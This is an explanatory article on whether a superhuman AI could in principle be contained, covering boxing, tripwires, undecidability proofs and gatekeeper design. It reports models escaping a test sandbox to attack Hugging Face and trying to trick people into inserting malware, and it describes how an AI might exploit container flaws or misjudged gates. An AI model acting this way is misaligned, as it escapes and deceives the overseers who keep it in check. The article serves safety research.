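# Whether a strongly superhuman AI could be contained in principle

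## What containing a superhuman AI would mean

AI containment, also called confinement or boxing, is the practice of using external restrictions to limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) can affect, regardless of its goals. These restrictions together form the container. They may include a locked room, a computer with no network connection, software that blocks certain operations, and a rule that two people read every message before it leaves the building. A gatekeeper is a person or program that decides what may pass between the AI and the world. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether any such arrangement could hold an AI far more capable than its keepers, though they have often used the same name for different questions.

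*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of containment proposals, defines containing an AGI as preventing, detecting or otherwise controlling what passes between it and people. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The review also argues that the field's vocabulary is too undeveloped to support a practical design. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, describe the box as isolating the AI except for limited communication with a human keeper. Most of the difficulty lies in that communication, because the AI is useless without it but can use it to affect the world.

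### Limits on ability and choice of motives

The main alternative to containment is alignment, which means making the AI's own aims acceptable so that safety does not depend on a container. The best-known version of this contrast is in chapter 9 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom treats the matter as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what goes wrong when someone acts on another person's behalf with different interests and better information. For example, a house-hunter who hires an agent cannot easily check how many houses the agent looked at. Engineers who build a very capable AI are in the same position, with an agent that may outthink them.

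Bostrom divides methods for controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He thinks engineers would have to put either kind in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be strong enough to resist.

Bostrom lists four methods of capability control. Physical boxing encloses the AI so that it can act only through a few devices, and informational boxing restricts its messages. At the extreme, the AI can only print "yes" or "no" on a teletype. Stunting means running the AI on slow hardware, with little memory, or with data from one narrow field. Bostrom sees a dilemma here, because an AI stunted too much is just another dull piece of software, while one stunted too little overcomes the handicap. Tripwires are monitors that shut the project down when they detect an attempt to breach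 the box, a new ability, or a suspicious change in the AI's internal processing. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, for instance by earning reward tokens that its keepers hand out and can destroy.

Incentives fit badly in this list. Danaher notes in his IEET summary that they seem to overlap with motivation selection, and he has a point, because an AI that doesn't care about tokens won't behave well to earn them. Strictly, then, containment covers boxing and tripwires. Stunting is a borderline case because it weakens the AI itself without changing its surroundings. A later essay, *Option control*, instead distinguishes an agent's options from its motives. In this account, the options depend on both the agent's environment and its capabilities, so changing either one can restrict them. Containment in the sense used here is mostly control of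 the environment.

Containment is attractive because, where it works, it protects people even if they cannot tell what goals their AI has. But it achieves less than alignment would. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, observes that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a superintelligence. They give nobody a safe way to use its full ability, and a less careful developer's unrestricted AI may soon overtake the contained one. The notes add that this view may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might turn out almost as useful as a friendly one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

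### What counts as an escape

An escape is any effect of the AI on the world that the people containing it did not mean to allow. Many people have a narrower picture, of a program that gets out over the internet and runs elsewhere. That picture caused much confusion in July 2026, when OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment during a hacking exercise. The models then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported. *AI escaped its sandbox*, an explainer for non-programmers that followed the incident, defines a sandbox as a virtual computer that keeps a program away from the real one, and an escape as any interaction with the system that the designers did not intend. By that definition, the models escaped as soon as they acted outside the limits of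 the test, whether or not a copy of them ever ran on an outside machine.

Copying out, which the explainer calls autonomous exfiltration, means that the AI puts itself on other servers and runs there independently of the organisation that made it. This is usually more serious for the keepers than an AI doing damage elsewhere from their own machines, because they can switch off a program on those machines but not a copy whose location they do not know.

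An AI can also affect the world without running any commands outside its limits, by getting people to act for it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, described similar behavior in August 2026. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried during testing to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. The abstract of *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, describes an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Those answers can still have wide effects through the people who act on them. If a keeper reads an answer and carries out the AI's plan, the logs of the machine's activity may show nothing wrong.

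This broad definition makes some cases hard to classify. Keepers consult an oracle because they want its answers to change what people do, so a useful answer differs from an escape only in whether the keepers meant to allow its effects, and they do not always know precisely what they meant to allow. Suppose that an AI designs a drug as requested, and the drug has a side effect that nobody had thought to rule out. Whether that is an escape, a mistake or bad luck depends on how the keepers framed their request and whether the AI foresaw the effect. A narrower definition would avoid such cases, but it would also count an AI as contained while it controlled the laboratory through its influence on the staff.

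### How capable an AI the dispute is about

A strongly superhuman AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including security and persuasion. Armstrong argues in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) that if intelligence implies the ability to achieve goals, a superintelligent system should be significantly better than people at achieving its own, leaving people with less power than the system. Security and persuasion matter most for containment because a container depends on secured machines and on people who must resist manipulation. If a system were superhuman at chemistry but mediocre at hacking, its skill in chemistry would not make it harder to contain unless its keepers followed its chemical recipes.

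Early transformative AI is weaker than strongly superhuman AI. The term refers to the first systems able to change the world greatly, for instance by automating research. Such a system might matter because it is cheap, fast and runs in thousands of copies, even if no single copy is cleverer than a good engineer. Arguments that assume an opponent of unlimited cunning do not automatically apply to it.

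An AI does not need to be superintelligent to escape. Axios presented the July attack as a problem with today's models, regardless of when stronger ones arrive. The attack is evidence that the containers developers use now are inadequate, but it is much weaker evidence about a container built from the start, regardless of expense, to hold something more capable than its builders.

### Four things a claim about containment has to fix

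"Containment is possible" is an incomplete sentence. A complete version would run like this: for every system *s* in some class *S*,

P(*s* escapes before time *T*) ≤ ε, while *s* in its container has usefulness of at least *U*.

Anyone who asserts or denies the claim has to specify which systems it covers (*S*), what guarantee it requires (ε), for how long (*T*), and how useful the AI must stay (*U*). People who disagree about containment are sometimes assuming different values for these variables.

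The difficulty of containment depends on which systems the container must hold. A container for every possible program must handle programs written by an enemy, programs that nobody understands, and programs whose behaviour nobody can predict. Containing one chosen design is easier, and the builders can reject any design they do not understand. This difference matters a lot to the mathematical argument against containment. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that the containment problem is incomputable, and adds that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

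The guarantee may be that escape is impossible (ε = 0) or only that it is unlikely. Engineers rarely offer zero risk, and bridges and aircraft would fail that standard too. But small risks accumulate. *AI escaped its sandbox* points out that even a low chance of harm from ordinary software agents adds up for someone who runs many of them each day. If a container has a one per cent chance of failing in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, over a decade, and about 63 per cent over a century. A hundred such containers run side by side for one year, also independently, give the same 63 per cent. The risk would be higher than these figures if the AI learns about its container as it goes, and lower if the keepers find and repair the flaws.

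A guarantee of containment is hard to discuss without specifying how long it must last. A container that holds a system for a three-week test may be unfit to hold it for a generation. Bloom and Multicore write that boxing an AGI is not likely to work "in the long term", which leaves open whether it could work in the short term. Much of the dispute is about whether short-term containment would be enough.

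The last consideration is usefulness. Securing Java, a guide to software security, describes the most secure machine in a footnote as one that is kept switched off, has its disk wiped, and is buried in a hole filled with concrete. The footnote adds that such a machine is "also useless". It would contain any program, because none could run on it, and it would do so with almost no risk for as long as the concrete lasted. The claim that no container could hold a superintelligence must therefore mean that no useful container could, and anyone who proposes a container that works must specify what comes out of it. Many arrangements are possible between the buried machine and an unrestricted internet connection, and hardly anyone in the dispute says exactly how much usefulness would be enough.

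### Four meanings of "in principle"

Even with all four values fixed, people who ask whether containment is possible "in principle" may have any of several tests in mind.

Some people who ask whether a superhuman AI could be contained "in principle" are asking whether guaranteed containment would involve a logical contradiction. The incomputability proof addresses this question. It assumes nothing about hardware or staff, so it doesn't show how well any particular building is guarded.

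For others, the question is whether the laws of physics allow containment. A running computer draws power and gives off heat, and its circuits can emit radio waves. Danaher's IEET summary mentions a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, as a possible remedy. It also reports Bostrom's opinion that a perfectly isolated system is virtually impossible, because any interaction with a human being compromises the isolation. No known law seems to forbid making physical leaks too faint to matter, but some people are uneasy about relying on known laws. Bloom and Multicore list the discovery and use of unknown physics among an AI's more speculative ways out, and it is hard to see what evidence could rule that out or make it likely.

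A third test is whether human engineers could build the container with their current tools, budgets and error rates. A container can be logically consistent and physically possible but still too difficult for any software team so far to build. Arguments about bugs, faulty hardware and tired guards concern this third test.

Finally, a containment method protects nobody unless developers use it, and a company that fears a rival may decline to. Bostrom expects similar trouble even inside a careful project, where sponsors may not accept the loss of function that comes with a box and developers may lose patience with tripwires that keep halting their work. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, a political scientist objected to how commentators on AI control write "we" and "us". Politics always includes a "them" with other values and other secrets, the commenter wrote, and technical people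 who forget this risk "spinning fairy tales".

For a fixed set of values, these tests go from weak to strict. Engineers cannot build anything that is logically impossible, and they can evidently build what competing companies already do. A proof that containment is logically impossible would therefore settle the whole matter, but a proof that it is logically possible would settle almost nothing. This holds only if the values stay fixed. A theorem about every possible program does not rule out a good container for one program, just as people can solve a particular equation without a universal method for solving equations.

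### The two camps

One camp holds that a sufficiently capable AI will escape any confinement. In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, writes that researchers have found boxing unlikely to succeed, "meaning powerful AI systems are uncontainable". He quotes an earlier work on a general consensus that nobody can maintain confinement, and cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a truly leakproof system impossible or at least pointless. Members of this camp give different kinds of reasons (a theorem, flaws in machines, the weakness of guards, the danger in the AI's answers themselves), so a reader who rejects one may still accept another. Yampolskiy also moves from "unlikely to be successful", a claim about risk, to "uncontainable", which sounds like a claim about possibility. That step requires an argument about how much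 risk, over how long, is too much.

The other camp is less united. Some of its members propose special containers that might hold an AI of any intelligence because they rely on mathematical proof or encryption and do not require anyone to outwit the AI. Others concede that a strongly superhuman AI could not be contained, but say that no one needs to contain one, since containment need only last while early systems help to make later ones safe. *Option control* falls somewhere between the camps. It calls it worryingly plausible that only a superintelligent agent could stop another, but does not treat this as obvious or rule out a strategy that denies superintelligent AIs any option of taking over together.

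*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) was an early paper to treat containment as a software engineering problem. It defines the problem as keeping an AGI from tampering with its environment without permission and keeping observations of it trustworthy while people test it. The second requirement is easy to overlook. If a box lets nothing out but the AI can falsify its instruments, the people testing the AI are safe for the moment but badly informed about it.

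Their example involves no malice. An AI learns to play Super Mario Brothers, and its only goal is a high score. Human players have already found bugs in such games that let them skip levels or run their own code, and to the AI these bugs are as much a part of the world as running and jumping. Once it has raised its score by exploiting bugs in the game, it has reason to look for bugs in the console and then in the server that runs it. There it may learn that the internet exists and that other games of Mario are being played badly. Ten years later, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack described much the same pattern, in which a model under test found a way to win a challenge through somebody else's computers.

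Babcock and colleagues derive six requirements from this. The container should block unintended channels in and out, including information that persists from one test to the next. It should protect logs and debugging data from the AI, and support tripwires that the AI can't remove or inspect in detail. It should also let researchers repeat a run exactly and restore the hardware to a pristine state, and it should keep simultaneous experiments from communicating. They judged that no software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but thought a team could build a secure container from existing techniques, monitoring and a few new parts. The parts would form layers, so the AI could attack an outer layer only after breaking the ones inside it, and would probably set off an alarm on the way.

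They were equally concerned with how much each measure would burden developers. A *light* measure takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, or as little as putting the off-button within reach. A *medium* one noticeably slows the AI or the work on it, and a *heavy* one severely reduces what the AI can do or how easily people can develop it. Limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers is a heavy measure. They write that it would be effective against an AI that might talk its way out, but would severely hamper the AI's usefulness. Earlier proposals for holding a superintelligence had mostly been heavy, and they thought these "too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects". They wanted to know whether lighter measures could still reduce the risk.

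Compared with the four values, "The AGI Containment Problem" makes a modest claim. It covers experimental AGIs, up to about human level, whose motives nobody knows. The guarantee is a reduction in risk, with layered mechanisms that "can go a considerable way" towards solving the problem in practice. Containment has to last only as long as a test, and the AI must stay useful enough for researchers to go on developing it. Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the paper in 2016, could therefore call powerful AI uncontainable four years later without contradicting himself.

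One of their more demanding requirements is that the container must stay secure even when the AI inside is significantly more intelligent than anyone expected, because researchers would use the container on systems whose abilities they have not yet measured. Testing is the main way to find out how intelligent such a system is, but the three point out that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves".

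## The argument from undecidable problems

Some argue from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve, that perfect containment of a superintelligence is logically impossible, however much its keepers spend on it. Unlike most arguments against containment, this one doesn't depend on a failure such as a bug or a gullible guard.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

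Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. The halting problem is to write a single program that can take any program and any input and correctly report, in finite time, whether the given program will ever stop on that input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no such program can exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem like this undecidable, which means that no single program can answer it correctly for every input.

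The proof starts by supposing that someone has written a perfect halting checker. A programmer can then write a new program that runs the checker on the new program's own code. The program loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect. Running a program and waiting can't replace a checker, because a program that is still running after a year may stop later.

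Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this from halting to almost everything else that programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Printing the word "hello" is one such property. For any program *M*, a programmer can write another that runs *M* silently and then prints "hello" if *M* finishes. A perfect detector of hello-printing programs would therefore reveal whether *M* halts, which no program can do for every *M*. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by counting.

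Safety looks like a property of behaviour. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a proposal for governing software agents, gives the example "This agent stays within its refund limit".

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the same trick against containment, with a theorem that had already appeared in their 2016 version of the paper. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They then split containment into two functions:

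- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(*R*, *D*) calls Harm. It disables the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

A solution to the containment problem has to give the right answer in finite time for every program and every input.

Next they write a two-instruction program called HaltHarm(*T*, *I*). It runs a Turing machine *T* on an input *I*, then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a short list of rules on an endless tape. For any ordinary program there is a Turing machine that does the same computation.) HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if *T* halts on *I*, so it harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*.

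Suppose Harm works for every program. Given HaltHarm as the program and the pair (*T*, *I*) as the input, it must return TRUE exactly when *T* halts on *I*. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. A Control function that worked without Harm is also impossible, because its choice to allow or disable HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* halts on *I*.

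The argument so far does not depend on intelligence. The authors connect it to superintelligence through Assumption 2. Because a superintelligence and the world it responds to are arbitrarily complex, they assume that *R* can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, and that *D* includes every input such a machine could take. They also assume that the language of *R* contains the operation HarmHumans(). A superintelligent machine could then behave like any Turing machine, so the impossibility result also applies to it. Their corollary is that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

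Assumption 2 reasonably describes a superintelligence, but it also describes a cheap laptop, apart from the laptop's limited memory. "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" itself quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. The paper also admits that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, and that people use phones anyway. It questions whether the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, which may adapt in ways nobody expects. That worry is sensible, but it comes from the system's power and adaptability rather than from the theorem, which would hold even if superintelligence were impossible.

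### One program or every program

The paper drew a lot of press attention, and within weeks the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main objection is that a theorem about all programs doesn't rule out analysing particular ones, which is what engineers do. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable.

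Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They write that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence would not belong to any of these classes. It would take the whole state of the world as its input, and people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary either, and a useful system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help.

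CSER is right that engineers can choose what to build, but choosing one program does not by itself remove undecidability, as computer security researchers learned in the 1970s. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied how access rights spread through a computer. They represented a system as a table with a row for each *subject* (typically a running program) and a column for each *object* (typically a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as reading it or owning it. A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. Such a system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right into a cell that lacked it. This is close to what someone containing an AI wants to know, which is whether the AI can ever acquire access it was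 not meant to have.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They used the table to simulate a Turing machine. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, stood for the cells of the tape, and special rights stood for the symbols written there. The commands imitated the machine's rules, and a right leaked exactly when the machine reached its final state. By simulating a universal machine, they also obtained a single fixed system whose safety no algorithm can decide for every starting table. Assumption 2 plays the same role in the argument about superintelligence, because even a single program, if it is universal, can imitate any other program when given the right input.

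So CSER's stronger point is the one about design. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table. In these systems the shortest route to a leak can't exceed a certain length, so the algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. The restriction is severe, since even creating a file takes two changes in their own model of UNIX. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in a proof about how hard this restricted problem is, and offered a correction. Other restrictions proved more useful. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

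Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not "dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would simply have to consider restricted or individual cases. The same advice applies to containers. The 1976 paper analyses the set of rules around the programs, and keepers have the advantage that they can make those rules simple even if the AI that has to obey them is too complicated for anyone to understand.

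A single program on a single input can still defeat analysis. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a readable program, a few lines long, that checks the even numbers from four upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, implies that it never will. Whether it ever opens the safe is technically decidable, because the answer is fixed and a program that prints that answer would be correct, but nobody knows which answer to print. Keepers who have to judge this program correctly have no known way to do so, and their obvious choice is to refuse to run it.

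### A gate that may refuse harmless programs

The Control function has to allow a run exactly when the run is harmless, so it must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem rules out doing both for all programs. A gate that refuses every run stops all harm without having to determine which runs are harmful, but it is useless. The interesting gates lie between that one and a perfect one.

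Pérez-Acle describes a setting in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides, from the code alone, whether each may run. The gatekeeper must base every approval or refusal on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He considers three rules separately: a program must never perform a forbidden action, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request.

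A program that breaks the rule against a forbidden action does so at some particular step, and the number of that step is enough to confirm the violation. No amount of watching can show that a program will never break the rule, and no other kind of checkable evidence can show this for every safe program. For the rule about secrets, neither obedience nor violation can always be confirmed, because two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and an output that seems to have stopped may only be slow. The same is true of the rule about answering requests, because there is always another request to come and a late answer may still arrive.

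Pérez-Acle proves that these cases follow a general pattern. Checkable evidence can confirm that a program obeys a rule about its visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour can settle the matter, whatever the program does afterwards. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" is such a rule. Containment is not, because it requires that the program never do certain things, and no finite record can rule out its doing them later. He also shows how to construct, for any given rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that certifies only safe programs can therefore never certify this one, so the search never ends and the program is harmless. The program is only slightly longer than the one that checks certificates under the rulebook.

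None of this prevents a gatekeeper from being perfectly reliable in what it lets through. Let *P* be the set of permitted programs and *O* the smaller set that the gatekeeper has a duty to admit. Pérez-Acle's condition is that the set *A* of programs it actually admits must satisfy

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The gatekeeper must admit every program in *O* and reject every program outside *P*, but it may admit or reject programs that are in *P* but not in *O*. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this whenever some set *A* that contains *O* and lies within *P* has a decidable membership test. If *O* contains only programs that load a number and return it, the test is trivial. Working systems already use this approach. For instance, the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs that extend the core of an operating system, admits those it can prove safe and rejects all others, including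 some safe ones.

A test that admits no bad programs can be much less useful because it also rejects many permitted ones. Pérez-Acle tried the crudest possible tests on all the toy machines with three to five internal states. Admitting only machines with no forbidden action anywhere never let a bad one through, but the share of permitted machines admitted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five. For the rule about secrets, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. Exact methods exist for machines this small, so these figures measure how crude the tests are, not the effect of undecidability. They do illustrate how a simple test can reject a larger share of permitted programs as programs grow.

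In terms of the four-part claim about containment, undecidability does not rule out ε = 0, a guarantee with no risk. It only means that a gate of this sort must reject some harmless programs, which lowers *U*, the usefulness of what remains. The remark by Alfonseca and colleagues about epidemics and poverty is best read as a claim about *U*, namely that a cautious gate could not approve anything worth asking of a superintelligence. They may be right, but this is a prediction about which programs people will need, and their theorem does not support it.

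### Predicting harm and blocking actions

Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if a control strategy prevents it from acting "when there is a reason to predict" that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. This definition makes containment depend on prediction, but most real containers work without it. A computer with no network connection sends nothing over the internet, whatever programs it runs, and a locked door stops people without anyone analysing their intentions.

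Keepers could contain HaltHarm without knowing whether *T* halts. Its dangerous step is a separate instruction, so they could run the program and intercept the call to HarmHumans() if it came, or run it on a machine that lacks the instruction. Pérez-Acle excludes monitors that intercept forbidden operations from the scope of his theorems because such monitors change what happens during a run and don't have to classify the unaltered program beforehand.

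*Intent-Driven Computing* objects that runtime monitors see effects only after execution, when the damage may already be done. This is a fair criticism of a monitor that reads logs every morning, but it has less force against a device that must approve each of the AI's messages before it reaches the outside world. Such a device still has to recognise a bad message. The example of a HarmHumans() instruction makes this look easier than it is, because no real computer has such an instruction. The harm may come from a paragraph of sensible-looking advice, or from twenty steps that are each harmless alone. Pérez-Acle states the same limitation of his own model, in which the forbidden operation is a specified event and does not represent harm in general.

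What blocking can achieve therefore depends on what the keepers want to block. A simple mechanism can limit the AI to one "yes" or "no" a day without any understanding of the AI. But if the keepers want to allow all harmless messages and block the rest, they must again predict what a program will do, and also what people will do with the messages.

The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained also relies, oddly, on the assumption that a computation can be perfectly contained. To show that HaltHarm harms people only if *T* halts, Alfonseca and colleagues have to rule out harm from running *T* itself. They do so on the ground that a Turing machine "is isolated from the external world". If running *T* could hurt someone, HaltHarm might do harm even when *T* never halted, and Harm's answer would no longer show whether *T* halts. They also require Harm to test *R* in isolation.

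There is no contradiction here, because a Turing machine is a mathematical object with no power cable or staff, so it is isolated by definition. This doesn't show how to isolate a real computer, but it also means the theorem cannot be evidence that isolating one is impossible.

The result makes better sense as a claim about release. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce it by supposing that keepers already have a perfect container, inside which experts can test a superintelligence to decide whether to let it out. Their theorem shows that no general method can guarantee a correct verdict for every possible system. This would undermine any plan to hold an AI only until a universal test had cleared it, but it gives no reason to think that the AI would get out in the meantime.

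### What finite memory changes

Unlike a Turing machine, a real computer has finite memory. A computer that can store *n* bits in total has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no outside input, then after 2ⁿ steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same loop forever. Given enough time, an observer can find out whether it halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps. Halting is therefore decidable for such machines, and so is whether they ever perform a specified action.

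Checking a machine with finite memory can still take a very long time. Ten bits of memory have 1,024 possible states, but a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, have a number of states more than 300,000 digits long. A machine with simple rules can also run for a very long time before it halts. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with just five internal states that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six, found by Pavel Kropitz in 2010, that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. Harrison and colleagues had earlier made a similar point about access rights. Limiting the number of files makes safety decidable, but deciding it probably still takes time exponential in the size of the table.

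A checker can sometimes tell that a program is safe by reading its code without running it, for example if the code contains no forbidden instruction. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this for every program and always be right. His proof reuses the trick behind the halting problem. Suppose the rule is "do not open the safe within *T* steps". For any checker, he constructs a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before *T* steps, the program has time to make the prediction false. So a checker that is always right must take about *T* steps on that program. For programs with *m* bits of memory and no time limit, the checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps and more memory than the programs it checks.

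In the worst case, predicting an hour of a program's behaviour by reading its code is no faster than running it for an hour in a sandbox. This limits checking, though the limit may be tolerable for keepers who only want to know about the next hour. The result also doesn't show what the program would do after that hour.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finiteness does less to avoid undecidability than it seems to. He is replying to Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 to avoid undecidability by restricting AI to machines that are certain to halt. His main tool is a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns first-order logic, the standard formal language of "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can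 list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any Turing machine, a logician can write a sentence describing a complete run that ends in a halt, laid out as a finite grid with time along one side and tape along the other. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the machine halts. A complete list of the sentences that hold in all finite structures would include the negation of the description for every machine that runs forever, and would therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify an AGI as safe across all possible finite hardware configurations.

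The conclusion depends on requiring a guarantee that covers machines of every size. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed finite structure, though the search may be hopelessly long. He thinks an AGI needs the wider guarantee because it would rewrite itself into a configuration nobody knows in advance. But an AI that rewrites itself inside a computer with *n* bits of memory still has only the same 2ⁿ possible states. It can go beyond them only by acquiring more hardware, which the container is meant to prevent. For a box of fixed size, Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore adds no difficulty beyond that of searching a very large space.

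His other main result depends more on self-modification. He assumes an AGI that can run any program and faces no general restriction on how it changes itself. Some of these changes turn a safe system into an unsafe one. He applies Rice's theorem and concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system's next change will leave it as safe, or as unsafe, as it was before. A safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and he thinks such a system no longer deserves to be called general. Keepers might accept the loss of ability and either freeze the AI or check it again after each change. Gumbau Mezquita includes AI boxing among the strategies that sacrifice ability in this way. He also acknowledges that his theorem does not show that any self-modifying system is in fact unsafe.

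### Small errors and hostile programs

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that programmers already deal with other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, they write, keepers would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. Much of the discussion of their paper has overlooked this concession. It greatly weakens the argument for anyone whose standard of containment allows a small ε, though small risks can add up over many decisions.

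A small error rate must mean that mistakes are rare across some population of programs, so its value depends on where the programs come from. It cannot mean a small chance of a mistake on every individual program. Pérez-Acle notes that if a gatekeeper used random choices and still had at least a two-thirds chance of judging each program correctly, a programmer could convert it into one that made no random choices and was always right, which is impossible.

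Pérez-Acle measured this for randomly generated programs. He generated 2.2 million, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from four to 24 instructions, and excluded those whose behaviour he could not settle. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then tested how many of these would get past a gatekeeper that ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing bad had happened. With eight steps, the gatekeeper missed none of the shortest unsafe programs but 30.2 per cent of the longest. With sixteen steps, it missed 2.9 per cent of the longest, and with 32 steps, 0.2 per cent. With 64 steps, it missed two programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more, it missed none.

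Longer tests did not eliminate every kind of error. When Pérez-Acle tested whether output depended on a secret, the gatekeeper still erred on the safe side, rejecting between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of innocent programs, depending on length, no matter how long the test ran. In the longest tests, all the wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when compared.

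The results changed when he wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers. He tested eight gatekeepers, including one that scanned the code for the forbidden instruction, one that flipped a coin and one that ran each program for half the allowed time. For each, he wrote a program that obtained the gatekeeper's verdict on its own code and then did the opposite. Seven of the gatekeepers were wrong at every time limit he tried. The exception was the one that ran the program for the full time. He described the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical".

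This matters a good deal for a strongly superhuman AI, because the programs in its container would not be a random sample. If the AI wanted to get out and knew how the gate worked, it could look for the rare cases that the gate misjudges. An average error rate measured on random programs would then be a poor guide to its chances of escape. Alfonseca and colleagues could fairly answer their critics that nobody should treat a superintelligence's programs as typical.

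But the trick program opens the safe only when the gatekeeper approves it. Refusing it is an error only because the program would have done nothing if it had run. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper that refuses everything was wrong every time in this sense, and the safe stayed shut. A cautious gatekeeper can therefore misjudge every such program without letting anything harmful through, as long as it rejects whatever it cannot prove safe and its code and hardware work as the keepers believe.

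## Flaws in the hardware and software of the container

Even a gatekeeper that refuses everything it cannot prove safe has to run on a real computer, under software that people wrote. Many of those who expect a superhuman AI to escape rely on this fact and not on any theorem. Their argument has three premises:

- Every container that people build differs in some way from its specification, the description of what it should do.
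- A sufficiently capable AI will find a difference that it can use.
- The keepers have to close every gap, but the AI needs only one.

If these premises are all true, a sufficiently capable AI can escape any container. Few engineers would deny that large systems have flaws. The premise that the AI will find a flaw it can use to escape is much less certain, because it requires both that the AI discover a flaw and that the flaw be enough to let it out.

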